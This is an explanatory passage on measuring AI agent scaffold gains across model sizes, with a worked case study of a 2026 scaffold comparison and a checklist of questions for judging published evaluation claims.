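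Measuring how a gain changes across models takes more data than measuring the gain on one model. If a gain is statistically significant on a weak model but not on a strong one, the gain has not necessarily shrunk, because the difference may be due to chance. With 500 questions per model and the rates in our example, the difference between two gains has a margin of error of about 3 points. Detecting a 2-point decline in the gain would take roughly 2,300 questions per model.

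*Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, from November 2026, shows how easily a trend can depend on the way it is calculated. It compares five scaffolds on 18 tasks, using four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. Mingbird, which the study's authors built, had the highest average at every size. The table gives four measures of how much the scaffold matters, on a scale from 0 to 1, using the 15 tasks with complete results.

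| Model size | Best minus worst scaffold | Same, without mini-SWE-agent | Mingbird's lead over goose | Mingbird's lead over its best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.653 | 0.533 | 0.523 | 0.461 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.601 | 0.286 | 0.246 | 0.246 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.791 | 0.791 | 0.482 | −0.061 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.782 | 0.318 | 0.262 | 0.071 |

The gap between the best and worst scaffolds seems to grow with model size while Mingbird's lead over its best rival shrinks, but neither trend is good evidence about scaffolds in general. Mini-SWE-agent needs replies in a format that the small Qwen models rarely produced, so it stayed near the bottom while the others improved. Mingbird's lead shrank because another scaffold, pi, started very low and had far more room to improve. At the largest size, Mingbird and goose both got full marks on 8 of the 18 tasks, so those tasks could not show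 any difference between them. The 3.7-billion-parameter model was the only one from the Granite family, so the jump at that size may have nothing to do with size.

The average scores were also unstable. With the smallest model, Mingbird averaged 0.664 in one round and 0.431 in another with the same settings. Its paired lead over goose was steadier, at 0.508 in the first round and 0.476 in a repeat. The study concludes that Mingbird did better than most of its rivals, but that four model sizes are too few to show whether its advantage grows or shrinks.

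It also tested Mingbird's central feature, six checks that run before the scaffold accepts a task as finished. Turning them off made no significant difference at any model size. With the smallest model, turning off a rule that blocks repeated commands lowered the average score by 0.411. A method can therefore work for a different reason than its developers expected.

### Questions to ask about a published claim

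- Did the method beat a vote, or repeated attempts with the same checker, at equal cost, including the tokens it reads?
- Did it beat the same revision step with no critique, and with an irrelevant one?
- Could an oracle label, a hidden test or a web page have given away the answer?
- How many answers did it repair, and how many did it spoil?
- How much does the score change when the same system runs again, and do the authors report every run?
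- Did the authors choose the prompts and the main comparison before they saw the test results?
- How much does each extra right answer cost?
- Does the gain hold across several strengths and families of model, in both points and error reduction, on tasks that the strongest model often fails?
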